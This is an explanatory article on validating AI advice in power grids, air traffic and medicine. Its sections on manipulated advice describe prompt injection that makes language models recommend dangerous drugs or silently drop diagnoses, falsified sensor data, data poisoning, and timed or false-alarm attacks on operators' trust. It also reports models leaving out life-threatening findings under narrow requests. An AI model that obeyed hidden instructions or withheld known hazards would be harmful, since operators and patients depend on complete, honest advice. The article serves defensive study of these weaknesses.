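# Checking AI advice in safety-critical operations: output validation, secure channels and the limits of the human in the loop

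## AI advisory systems and the people who act on them

An AI advisory system is software that recommends an action or gives an assessment and leaves the decision to a person. Air traffic managers, plant engineers and physicians already work with such systems, and developers are preparing others for power grid control rooms. The operator is the person who receives the advice, with the training to judge it and the authority to act on it. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each recommended action before it takes effect.

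AI advisory systems depend on the operator to notice when the advice is wrong. The advice may be wrong by accident, because of a faulty sensor or a model error, or it may be manipulated, meaning that somebody deliberately altered the data, the model, the message or the display. Either way, the operator can notice only by checking the advice against a second source of information, and needs time to do so.

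Automatic control acts without human approval. A protective relay on a power line, for example, opens a breaker when the current stays too high for too long. Many arrangements fall between this and a system that only displays suggestions. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, worked through several of them with European grid, rail and air traffic organisations. In one case, an AI proposes when to split or merge sectors of airspace, a job that human supervisors now do alone. At low levels of automation, the supervisor would weigh each proposal, ask for an explanation and adjust the plan. Under "management by consent", the AI would carry out the plan once a human approved it. Under full automation, the human could only revise a plan that had already taken effect, and would no longer be in the loop.

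### A grid operator with fourteen minutes

When a power line carries too much current, it overheats and the metal expands. If nobody relieves the line in time, it disconnects automatically. Grid engineers can relieve it by changing how the lines connect, shifting generation from one plant to another, limiting consumption or drawing on batteries. According to Mussi and colleagues, they look for the right remedy largely by hand, from experience, and test it in a simulation before using it. The industry partners in that work propose an AI assistant that would recommend the remedy.

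In a hypothetical example from such a control room, a storm knocks out one line at 14:00, and the load on its neighbour, line A, climbs to 112% of what it can carry continuously. Protection equipment will disconnect line A at 14:20. Its power would then shift to other lines, which could overload in turn. At 14:01 the AI recommends opening one breaker at a nearby substation to move part of the power to line B.

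The operator sees the proposed switching step on a network diagram, beside forecasts that line A would fall to 91% of its limit and line B would rise to 88%. Another figure shows the heaviest loading anywhere in the area if one more line failed. Grid engineers routinely plan for that further failure and call it the N−1 condition.

How long the operator has to check all this follows from what Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide, the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work:

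Last Time To Decide = deadline − lead time of the action

If the switching takes five minutes, the operator must start it by 14:15, which leaves 14 minutes from the arrival of the advice. A remedy with a lead time of 15 minutes, such as bringing up a reserve power plant, would leave only four.

In fourteen minutes, the operator has time for some checks but not others. Comparing the loading the AI reports with the readings on the ordinary control system takes seconds. Running the proposed switching through the simulator takes a few minutes, and repeating the run with one more line out of service takes a few more. Telephoning a field crew to confirm that a breaker is in the position shown on the screen may take longer than the time available, particularly in a storm with other alarms sounding.

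The quick checks are also the less independent ones. Suppose the control system lists a breaker as closed when it is open. The AI and the simulator both work from that record, so the simulation will confirm the bad advice. The telephone call would expose the error, but it is the check people are most likely to skip under time pressure.

The recommendation passes through seven stages before it reaches the breaker, and at each stage something can go wrong or someone can catch a problem.

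| Stage | What happens there | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Sensors, forecasts and records describe the situation | Line currents, breaker positions, weather and demand forecasts |
| Model | Software turns the data into a recommendation | The AI compares switching options and picks one |
| Validator | A component checks the output automatically before the operator sees it or acts on it | A program tests whether the step would overload another line |
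| Channel | A communication path carries the output | The message travels from a server to the control room |
| Display | A screen presents the advice | The diagram shows the switching step and the forecast loadings |
| Operator | A trained person accepts, changes or rejects it | The engineer compares, simulates and decides |
| Action | Equipment carries out the decision | The breaker opens and power moves to line B |

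The validator's work is called output validation. A channel is secure if the receiver can verify who sent a message, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it is not a replay of an old one. A secure channel does not protect against a recommendation that was already wrong when it left the model.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what the system missed

A commission error is acting on wrong advice. The operator makes one if they open the breaker because the AI recommended it and line B then overloads because the breaker record was wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a third line, C, might also be heating up without any warning from the AI, and the operator, busy with line A, might never look at C's readings even though they are on the next screen.

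Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information, can produce both errors. An operator who has no other reading to consult, or no time to consult it, may accept the same bad recommendation without being biased. Training may help against the bias, but it cannot add a missing sensor or give the operator more time.

Requiring human approval does not protect against omission errors. It stops the process until somebody has looked at a recommendation, and for line C there is no recommendation. Only an operator who watches the grid independently of the AI will find the problem.

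The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check stops. If the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, 20 of them wrong, and the operator rejects 12 of those 20, the operator's catch rate is 60% and eight wrong actions go ahead. The rate applies to one check under particular conditions, and the same operator might catch fewer wrong outputs with four minutes instead of fourteen.

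A catch rate also means little without the number of false alarms, which are warnings about outputs or situations that are in fact sound. A validator that objected to everything would catch every error but be useless. Suppose a validator stops 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and wrongly objects to 5% of the 980 sound ones. It raises 61 warnings a year, of which 49 are false alarms. An operator who learns that four in five warnings are unfounded has a reason to dismiss them all, including the 12 that are correct. False alarms make up such a large share of the warnings because wrong recommendations are rare, and that share grows as the AI improves, unless the validator improves too.

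### An advisory system across US airspace

While the grid assistant remains a proposal, the United States is already using an advisory system nationally. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 air route traffic control centers, which handle aircraft between airports. Three days before the launch, Kavi and Demirjian (2026), in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, had reported that nationwide deployment was expected by 2028.

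SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to find congestion before it builds up, then recommends changes to schedules and routes. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them on to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion Across Entire US* (2026), local air traffic controllers make that last decision. It matters which of them is the operator, because a manager planning the next few hours has more time to question a reroute than a controller with aircraft on the screen.

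According to the same report, the Washington specialists are responsible for validating the recommendations, so the FAA relies on people for work that a validator would do automatically in the chain above. Several people therefore stand between the model and the aircraft, and how many separate checks they provide depends on what information each of them uses. The FAA presents SMART's single shared picture of the airspace as an advantage, since airlines and the agency used to plan from different data, and it surely helps them coordinate. But people who all look at the same picture are poorly placed to notice an error in it, and a facility that receives advice two other offices have already approved may treat it as settled.

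The FAA's documents clearly indicate that SMART is for planning the flow of traffic, not for keeping aircraft apart. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a "planning layer" alongside existing systems, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated. According to the FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the tool is meant to prevent congestion by coordinating schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) cites a participant in the agency's AI effort who said that the effort did not focus on "safety critical functions".

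The FAA describes SMART as identifying "potential conflicts before they occur". The fact sheet uses "conflicts" to mean clashes between plans, which today may be discovered only when a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The phrase can be misread because a conflict in air traffic control ordinarily means two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

A bad SMART recommendation would first cause delay, wasted fuel or too much traffic in one sector. It would not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course, because planning traffic and separating aircraft are distinct jobs. But excess traffic does affect safety. Mussi and colleagues note in their account of air traffic management that more aircraft in a sector add to the workload of the controller, who has to keep them apart, and raise the risk of a critical event.

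The FAA credits the tool with helping to reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three or four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in seven weeks. These figures measure the tool's benefit, but they don't include how many recommendations were poor or how many of those the specialists and facilities turned down, which are both needed to calculate a catch rate.

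In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress called on the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, staff training and oversight. They asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards the tool had to meet before it went nationwide. If the 90 days began with the launch, they run until 20 December, and the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan reports that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

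Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries. Other critics complained that the $875 million programme will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, according to Rose (2026) in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

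### The role the rules give the human

The FAA's answer to worries about SMART is that people stay responsible, and official guidance for other industries says the same. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes such as a power grid or a water plant. The main joint statement for OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary.

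The agencies state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," by which they mean physical safety, or preventing the equipment under control from harming people and property. How people should exercise that responsibility depends on how directly the AI acts. If a more passive system only makes recommendations, a plant can feed them into its existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where an AI does change control logic, they want safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to create points at which a person can intervene.

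The grid assistant counts as passive. The agencies list supporting operators' decisions as one use of AI in supervisory systems and note that predictive models trained on operating data typically provide this support. Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, more often serve the business side of a company.

The agencies also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Read narrowly, this rules out only decisions made by a model, but the agencies' reason for the warning also applies to advice. Language models can hallucinate, or fabricate plausible but false answers, and so give operators incorrect information for their own decisions. A made-up line loading, for example, does harm when an operator believes it. The agencies describe this failure but don't cite a measured error rate, so they give no threshold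 at which a better model would become acceptable.

Much of the rest concerns what operators need for their approval to be meaningful. Staff should learn to test AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings or their own senses, and should know what to do when an output proves invalid. Owners should know how often the system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and should compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. They should also keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

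The agencies count on human oversight to detect and correct the AI's errors, but they also warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills, that staff may misread its outputs, that false alarms distract operators, and that people may miss critical information when the AI misses it, which is in effect an omission error. Explanations of the AI's reasoning might help, but the agencies call it an open question whether current techniques are adequate for OT.

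Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The article emphasizes this bias for systems that provide recommendations for human decisions. The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, so whether Article 14 covers the grid assistant depends on whether it counts as such a component.

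Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify what share of an AI system's errors human overseers must catch. It requires a second person to confirm a decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. An operator can be fully aware of automation bias and still have no independent reading of the breaker when it is time to act. Mussi and colleagues note that regulation increasingly requires adequate human oversight, but how far such oversight is feasible remains an open question.

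The Act as adopted applied these duties to listed uses, including electricity supply, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Readers therefore can't rely on the original date to tell whether Article 14 applies to a particular control room today.

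## How wrong or manipulated advice reaches the operator

Advice can go wrong at any stage between the sensors and the operator's screen, and the stage determines which of the operator's checks can expose the error. If somebody alters the AI's message on its way to the control room, the operator can compare it with the true line loadings, which the ordinary control system still shows. That comparison can't expose a faulty line sensor, because the AI's message and the control system then show the same wrong number.

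| Stage | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A sensor fails, or a record lists an open breaker as closed | Somebody falsifies readings, corrupts training data or hides instructions in a document |
| Model | Conditions move away from those in the training data, or the model invents a fact or leaves out a hazard | Somebody alters the model or its standing instructions |
| Validator | The validator relies on the same wrong record as the model | Somebody feeds both of them the same false data |
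| Channel | A message arrives late or not at all | Somebody alters, delays or replays a message |
| Display | The screen freezes on an old value | Somebody changes the values or silences the alarms |
| Operator | The operator has no time to check | Somebody times bad advice for a busy moment, or causes a stream of false alarms |

### False readings, records and training data

Power grid records contain errors even without an attack. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested the effect of several such errors on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Standard statistical tests caught the gross errors, such as a wrong switch position, but missed small ones, such as a solar unit listed on the wrong phase (one of the supply's three circuits). A control room that runs these tests might therefore catch the wrongly recorded breaker in the grid example before the AI uses the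 record.

The tests compare each reading with the value that the other readings imply. They work poorly where there are few other readings, because a false one then pulls the estimate of the whole grid towards itself and hardly stands out. In Xia's grid, there were few other readings to check solar telemetry against. Solar telemetry is also exposed to attack because it often travels through vendors' cloud services. Xia notes that in 2025 researchers disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

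Xia then tested 1,654 requests for solar units to export more power, each deliberately set close to the voltage limit. An automated checker simulated the result of each request before deciding whether to approve it. With falsified solar telemetry, the checker approved 95% of the requests that would have broken the limit. This rate would presumably be lower for requests further from the limit. An AI that proposed the approved requests from the same telemetry would have agreed with the checker, but their agreement would not have shown that the requests were safe.

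Training data can be wrong too. CISA and its partner agencies warn of data poisoning, in which bad examples enter the training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model learns a false pattern from them. An operator can't detect this by checking current readings, because those may all be correct.

### Instructions hidden in text

An advisory system built on a language model may read maintenance logs, discharge letters or guidelines as well as measurements. In a prompt injection, someone places text where the model will treat it as an instruction. The injection is direct if the text is in the user's message, and indirect if it is in a document the model reads.

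In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no built-in boundary between the developer's instructions and other people's words. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. Programmers could stop SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by making the software treat user input strictly as data. No equivalent exists for language models, so David C expects that developers may only ever be able to reduce the risk.

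Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how often such attacks work. They simulated 12 consultations in which a patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. They ran each consultation on each of three small commercial models, three times as written and three times with instructions added to the patient's message before it reached the model, for a total of 108 dialogues of each kind. The instructions promoted an unsuitable or dangerous treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache, sometimes with invented research to support it.

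The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 altered dialogues (94%) and in 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the altered dialogues.

In a small follow-up in October 2025, the researchers used prompt injection to try to make three leading models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it without the injection. The follow-up covered a single scenario, and all of these models are now at least a year old, so current ones may do better. No physician took part in either test, so the results measure how often bad advice would reach a physician, who might well refuse to prescribe thalidomide.

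Other manipulations produce answers that look ordinary. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma 3, an openly available model. In one test, the instructions made the model leave out the patient's illnesses. For one patient, the model named a kidney cancer when it summarized the unaltered letter but offered only general reassurance when it summarized the altered one. Two physicians who judged a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions. A missing diagnosis leaves no trace in a summary, so a physician has to find it by reading the full letter, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

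In another test, the instructions steered the model towards a particular blood-pressure drug. The model recommended it in 35 of 50 cases or in all 50, depending on how the researchers hid the instructions. Without the instructions, it never recommended the drug. In the version that worked every time, the answer listed the drug among several similar options and showed no sign of the instructions.

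The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of the danger to patients. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared instructions in the user's question with instructions in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update, across 13 models. When the instructions were in a retrieved document, a larger share of the failures were moderate rather than severe. Each of these test items already contained the false document, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would retrieve one in practice.

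Language models that work on power grids have the same weakness. In Xia's simulated grid, they approved unsafe actions because of a note injected into the material they read, and also because of accidental errors in the phase records.

### What the model gets wrong or leaves out

A model can also fail on sound inputs. CISA and its partners describe drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. For instance, a grid model trained before a large wind farm opened may misjudge power flows afterwards. Language models can invent facts or give harmful advice without an attacker. Hauke and colleagues cite an evaluation of 31 language models on 100 real consultations between family doctors and specialists. It found potential for severe harm in up to 22% of cases.

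A model may also leave out a hazard it can recognise if nobody asks about it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, put together 64 radiology descriptions that each contained a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

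The models could recognise these findings, since they reported the same ones under the open request. They also completed the assigned nodule work-up in 91% of cases, so a test that scored only nodule work-ups would have rated them highly.

Among three larger models, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the second finding in 83% to 96% of its answers to narrow requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but only nine of its answers to the ordinary nodule request were usable for the comparison.

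Another request in the study was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and the four original models obeyed it every time. In that case, it is fair to say the models were simply following instructions. That defence is less convincing for the ordinary work-up, because a physician who asks about a nodule would surely want to hear about a collapsed lung.

Shin also had a second model look for critical findings missing from the first model's report. The second model identified the missing finding in all 24 cases, and raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 cases that had no such finding. The study used short constructed texts and language models as judges, so the rates could differ for real scans and reports.

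In the grid example, an operator who asks a language-model assistant how to relieve line A might get a correct answer but no information about line C. This would be an omission error, caused partly by the wording of the question.

### The message and the screen

Advice that is correct when it leaves the model can still arrive late. CISA and its partners note that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT and cloud connections can add delay. In the grid example, a five-minute delay would leave the operator nine minutes instead of fourteen. With a fifteen-minute delay, the advice would arrive at 14:16, a minute too late to use.

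An attacker could also replay an old message. Yesterday's recommendation to open the same breaker would be authentic and unaltered, but it might be wrong for today's power flows. A secure channel would detect the replay.

Attackers have already falsified the data operators see, though in conventional control systems rather than AI advisers. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies, reports that hackers affiliated with Iran have disrupted industrial controllers in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March 2026. The hackers manipulated data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without warning. An operator at such a site who checked an AI's advice against the display would have been comparing it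 with false data.

### How changed advice can change the action

The AI in the grid example can't open a breaker, but an attacker who changes its advice may get the operator to open one. Security specialists call a component a "confused deputy" if it has privileges that an attacker lacks and can be tricked into using them for the attacker. David C applies the idea to language models, but it also fits an operator who acts on manipulated advice.

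Manipulating an AI's advice can be easier than attacking the equipment directly. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) studies an AI that recommends remedies for overloaded power lines. It concentrates on attacks on the AI's input data, partly because commands to the equipment run through operational technology (OT) systems with high security standards.

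Suppose an attacker makes line B look less heavily loaded than it is. Opening the breaker would push line B to 108% of its limit, but the AI calculates 88% from the false reading and recommends opening it. The operator sees the same figures as in the original example. At 14:06 the operator opens the breaker through the normal procedure. Line B overloads, and the log records an authorised switching action by a qualified person.

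If the attacker altered only the AI's copy of the reading, the operator could have caught the error by glancing at line B on the ordinary control system. If the false reading also fed the control system and the simulator, both would have supported the advice, and the operator would have needed a separate measurement, perhaps from the far end of line B.

An attacker can also try to keep the operator from acting. A false forecast that the load on line A will soon fall by itself could keep the operator waiting past 14:15, and line A would disconnect at 14:20. As with line C, requiring human approval does not protect against this.

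Still, manipulating the advice is less certain to work than direct control. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out in *Position* that even after an attacker fools the AI, the wrong output must still become the final decision. Attackers who can reach the controllers directly, as in the FBI's cases, don't need to manipulate the advice. Doing so makes most sense where the controls are well protected and the operators usually follow the AI.

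### Accidental errors and chosen errors

Xia notes that a malicious change to a grid parameter looks the same in the evidence as an accidental one. But an attacker can choose which error to cause and when, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

This matters for the interpretation of catch rates. The operator in the earlier calculation rejected 12 of 20 wrong recommendations. Suppose that 15 of the 20 looked odd and the operator rejected 12 of those, while the other five looked plausible and all got through:

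Ordinary catch rate = (15/20 × 80%) + (5/20 × 0%) = 60%

The 60% catch rate is an average over the mix of errors that occur by accident. An attacker can produce only plausible errors, for which the catch rate is zero. An attacker can also add wrong recommendations to the accidental ones, raising the error rate above the AI's ordinary 2%.

An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, each rejected attempt may alert somebody, which gives the attacker a reason to try less often.

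Tjhay and colleagues compared random errors with deliberately chosen ones on a small simulated grid. In their mildest random setting, each five-minute step had a 20% chance of a new fault in one reading, and faults lasted half an hour on average, so slightly more than one reading was wrong at a time on average. The grid kept running about 95% as long as it did without faults. The researchers then let a second program learn which readings to falsify and when. The grid ran less than 30% as long under this attack.

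The number of errors probably doesn't explain the whole gap between random faults and the learned attacker. At the 80% random setting, faults changed about 27 of the AI's choices per 1,000 steps, and the grid still ran more than 90% as long as normal. The learned attacker changed 53, only about twice as many. Persistence alone was not enough either, since another attacker altered readings by up to 10% at every step and did little damage. The AI acted without human approval in all these runs. A dispatcher might have noticed some of the learned attacker's cruder changes, such as replacing a reading with zero.

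The timing of wrong advice also affects how people respond to it. Fan and colleagues modelled a person who relies on an AI after good results and stops after a bad one. In their simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. An error at the start of a series of tasks makes the person distrust the AI and decide alone, while an error at the end comes when trust is high.

They assumed that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the person 10%. If one attack in ten tasks always causes an error, their formulas give an overall error rate of 19% for an attack on the first task and 28% for an attack on the last. The difference arises entirely because the person is assumed to be more accurate than the AI. If the AI were more accurate, the early attack would do more harm, because it would lead the person to stop relying on good advice.

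No people took part in these simulations, and there is little other research to compare them with. Among 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025, Fan and colleagues found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

### False alarms as an aim

An attacker may want operators to stop using the system. The validator in the earlier calculation raised 61 warnings a year, of which 12 were correct. If an attacker caused one more false alarm every day, the total would rise to 426 and fewer than 3% would be correct. Operators would either lose time investigating the warnings or have even more reason to dismiss them all.

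CISA and its partners warn that even accidental false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns. An attacker with this aim doesn't need plausible errors, because the attack works when operators notice them. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people hesitated to use an AI after seeing a few conspicuous errors. They add that bad experiences weigh more heavily than good ones, so operators may be slow to trust the system again after the false alarms stop.

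## Automated checks on an AI output before it is shown

A validator can stop some wrong advice before the operator sees it. It receives the AI's output, usually with data about the situation, and passes the output on, blocks it, attaches a warning or returns it to the model for another attempt. The five main kinds of validator differ in what they compare the output with.

| Check | Compares the output with | Returns | Errors that pass |
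|---|---|---|---|
| Format, range and rules | A list of permitted actions and values | A pass, or the rule that the output breaks | Permitted actions that are wrong for the situation |
| Simulation | Physical limits, after calculating the action's effect | Predicted values and any broken limits | Errors in the data or in the simulated system |
| Runtime assurance | The boundary beyond which a simple backup could no longer keep the system safe | The output, or the backup in its place | Poor advice that stays inside the boundary |
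| Uncertainty | The size of the model's past errors | A range or set of answers, or no answer | Confident errors in unfamiliar or manipulated cases |
| Comparison | Another model's answer or a separate reading | Agreement or disagreement | Mistakes that both sources share |

### Format, range and rule checks

The simplest validator tests the output against fixed requirements. *Grid-Orch* (2026) describes a language-model assistant that runs grid simulations through 36 software tools, each of which does one job, such as reading a voltage. Each tool's definition states the type of value each parameter takes, and the server checks the model's request against this definition before running any code. A request with the word "high" where the tool needs a number never reaches the simulator. A range check adds upper and lower bounds. For example, the assistant can move voltage regulators between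 positions −16 and +16, so this check would stop a request for position 20.

Rules can also depend on the situation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) had a language model propose which power lines to open after a utility had shut off others to prevent wildfires. The model writes its plan in a fixed notation, and a program checks that the notation is valid, that every line in the plan is still available and that the plan opens no more lines than allowed, which was three in most tests.

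Where there is no fixed bound, a validator can check for unusual values. In an example from CISA and its partners, an AI recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and a statistical check flags outliers in the predicted downtime. If a pump is normally out for ten hours, this check would flag a prediction of 300 hours, but it would miss a ten-hour prediction for the wrong pump.

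All these checks are fast and can report why they rejected an output. They catch malformed commands, forbidden actions and equipment invented by a language model. But the recommendation in the grid example would pass even if it would overload line B, because the breaker exists, the operator is allowed to open it, and a single switching step is within any reasonable limit.

### Simulating the recommended action

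A physical check calculates what the action would do. For a power grid, the standard method is a power-flow calculation. It uses the generation and demand at each substation, the lines in service and their electrical properties to find how much power each line would carry.

Chehade and Zhu use a simplified version to plan the switching. It requires that the power entering each substation equals the power leaving it, and that on every line

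flow = difference in voltage angle between the two ends ÷ reactance

The voltage angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage at a point, and reactance measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. The computer solves these equations together for the whole grid, and the validator compares each line's flow with its limit.

Suppose that line A in the grid example can carry 500 megawatts (MW) continuously and line B 400 MW. Line A now carries 560 MW, or 112% of its limit, and line B carries 247 MW. The calculation shows that opening the breaker would move 105 MW from A to B:

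Line A: (560 − 105) ÷ 500 = 91%

Line B: (247 + 105) ÷ 400 = 88%

Both lines would be within their limits. For the N−1 condition, the validator repeats the calculation with each of the other lines out of service. If line D carries 300 MW and 15% of that would shift to line B when D failed, then

Line B without line D: (352 + 0.15 × 300) ÷ 400 = 99%

The recommendation passes with 3 MW to spare, so an error of 4 MW in the reading for line B could reverse the result. The utility could require a safety margin of 5%, but the validator would then reject this recommendation even if every reading were correct.

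The simplified calculation leaves out voltage, so Chehade and Zhu also ran a full power-flow calculation on a standard test network with 186 lines. With plans from an untrained version of the language model, the calculation failed to find a workable state of the grid in half of the scenarios. After they trained the model on plans from an optimisation program, the failure rate fell below 10%. A small conventional neural network trained on the same plans had the lowest failure rate. The study used only 200 simulated shutoffs for training and testing combined, so these rates are approximate.

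Mussi and colleagues list thermal, voltage and stability limits among the constraints on a grid. Even a full power-flow calculation doesn't cover all of these, because it describes the grid only once it has settled. Testing whether the grid stays stable in the seconds after a switching step requires a different simulation.

A validator can also return the violations to the model so that it can try again. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example in which a language-model agent disconnects a line, runs a power-flow calculation and finds the voltage too high at two points. The agent lowers the generator settings, runs the calculation again and finds no violations. It counts any voltage outside 95% to 105% of the normal value, or any line above its limit, as a violation. Repeated attempts improve the plan only to the extent that the simulated grid matches the real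 one.

A physical check can catch wrong advice whatever the cause. If someone tampers with the AI to make it recommend overloading line B, the simulation will show the overload, provided that the validator works from correct data. The check also saves the operator several minutes. But an operator who then runs the same simulation on the same data learns almost nothing new.

### Runtime assurance

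Runtime assurance lets engineers use components that are too complex to prove safe, by adding a simple monitor that can overrule them. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for automatic control. It has an advanced controller that performs well but is not fully verified, a simple safety controller that is verified, and a decision module that chooses between them.

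The decision module repeatedly predicts where the advanced controller's next command would take the system from its current state. If the safety controller could still recover from there, the command goes through. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over. The module has to switch before anything is visibly wrong. For example, if a diving aircraft needs 250 metres to pull up, switching at 200 metres is too late.

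With this design, engineers need to verify only the safety controller and the decision module. The advanced controller can't take the system beyond the point of recovery, however faulty it is, even if someone has sabotaged it. This holds only if the decision module has accurate data on the system's state. A false altitude reading could keep it from switching to the safety controller in time.

When the output is advice, the monitor can change only what the operator sees. It can withhold the recommendation or replace it with one from a conventional tool or a standing procedure. If there is no replacement, the operator becomes the backup, and engineers cannot verify an operator the way they verify a simple controller. The operator may also depart from the approved advice, such as by carrying out only half of a two-step plan.

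The monitor must also leave time for a person to act. Suppose the backup in the grid example is the reserve power plant, which the operator must start by 14:05. If the operator needs two minutes to read the message and decide, the monitor has to reject the AI's advice by 14:03, two minutes after the advice arrives. Even a correct rejection at 14:06 would be too late for the reserve plant to help.

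Withholding advice can also be unsafe. Chehade and Zhu's system can generate several plans and discard those that fail its checks. If none passes, it defaults to doing nothing, which in the grid example means losing line A.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that warns test pilots but leaves them in control. These pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares that prediction with simulated flights that stayed safe or became unsafe. It then shows the pilot a measure of risk and alerts the pilot when the risk passes a chosen level.

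The researchers tested the monitor on 500 simulated flights, counting a flight as unsafe once its sideways acceleration reached half the force of gravity. The share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed within the chosen limit. No pilots took part. People need roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal they are expecting, so a real pilot would need more notice than that, and the monitor would have to predict further ahead, which is harder. A simpler check, which compared the predicted acceleration directly with the known limit, worked at least as well. The more general method is meant for hazards that engineers can't express as a single limit.

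CISA and its partners recommend a slower form of the same idea, in which owners set thresholds for returning a plant to its non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. This protects against a system that is getting worse, but it can't stop the first bad recommendation.

### Uncertainty checks and conformal prediction

An uncertainty check withholds outputs that are too likely to be wrong. Many models give a probability with each answer, but that probability may be very inaccurate. Conformal prediction corrects for this using past cases where the right answer is known. It produces a range or set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version.

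Suppose a utility wants to know how far it can trust the AI's forecasts of line loadings after a switching step. It collects n = 999 past switching steps that were not part of the AI's training data and proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate a calibration score for each past case, with higher scores for worse predictions. Here the score is the gap between the forecast and the measured loading, in percentage points.
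2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.05 the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Say that it is 7 points.
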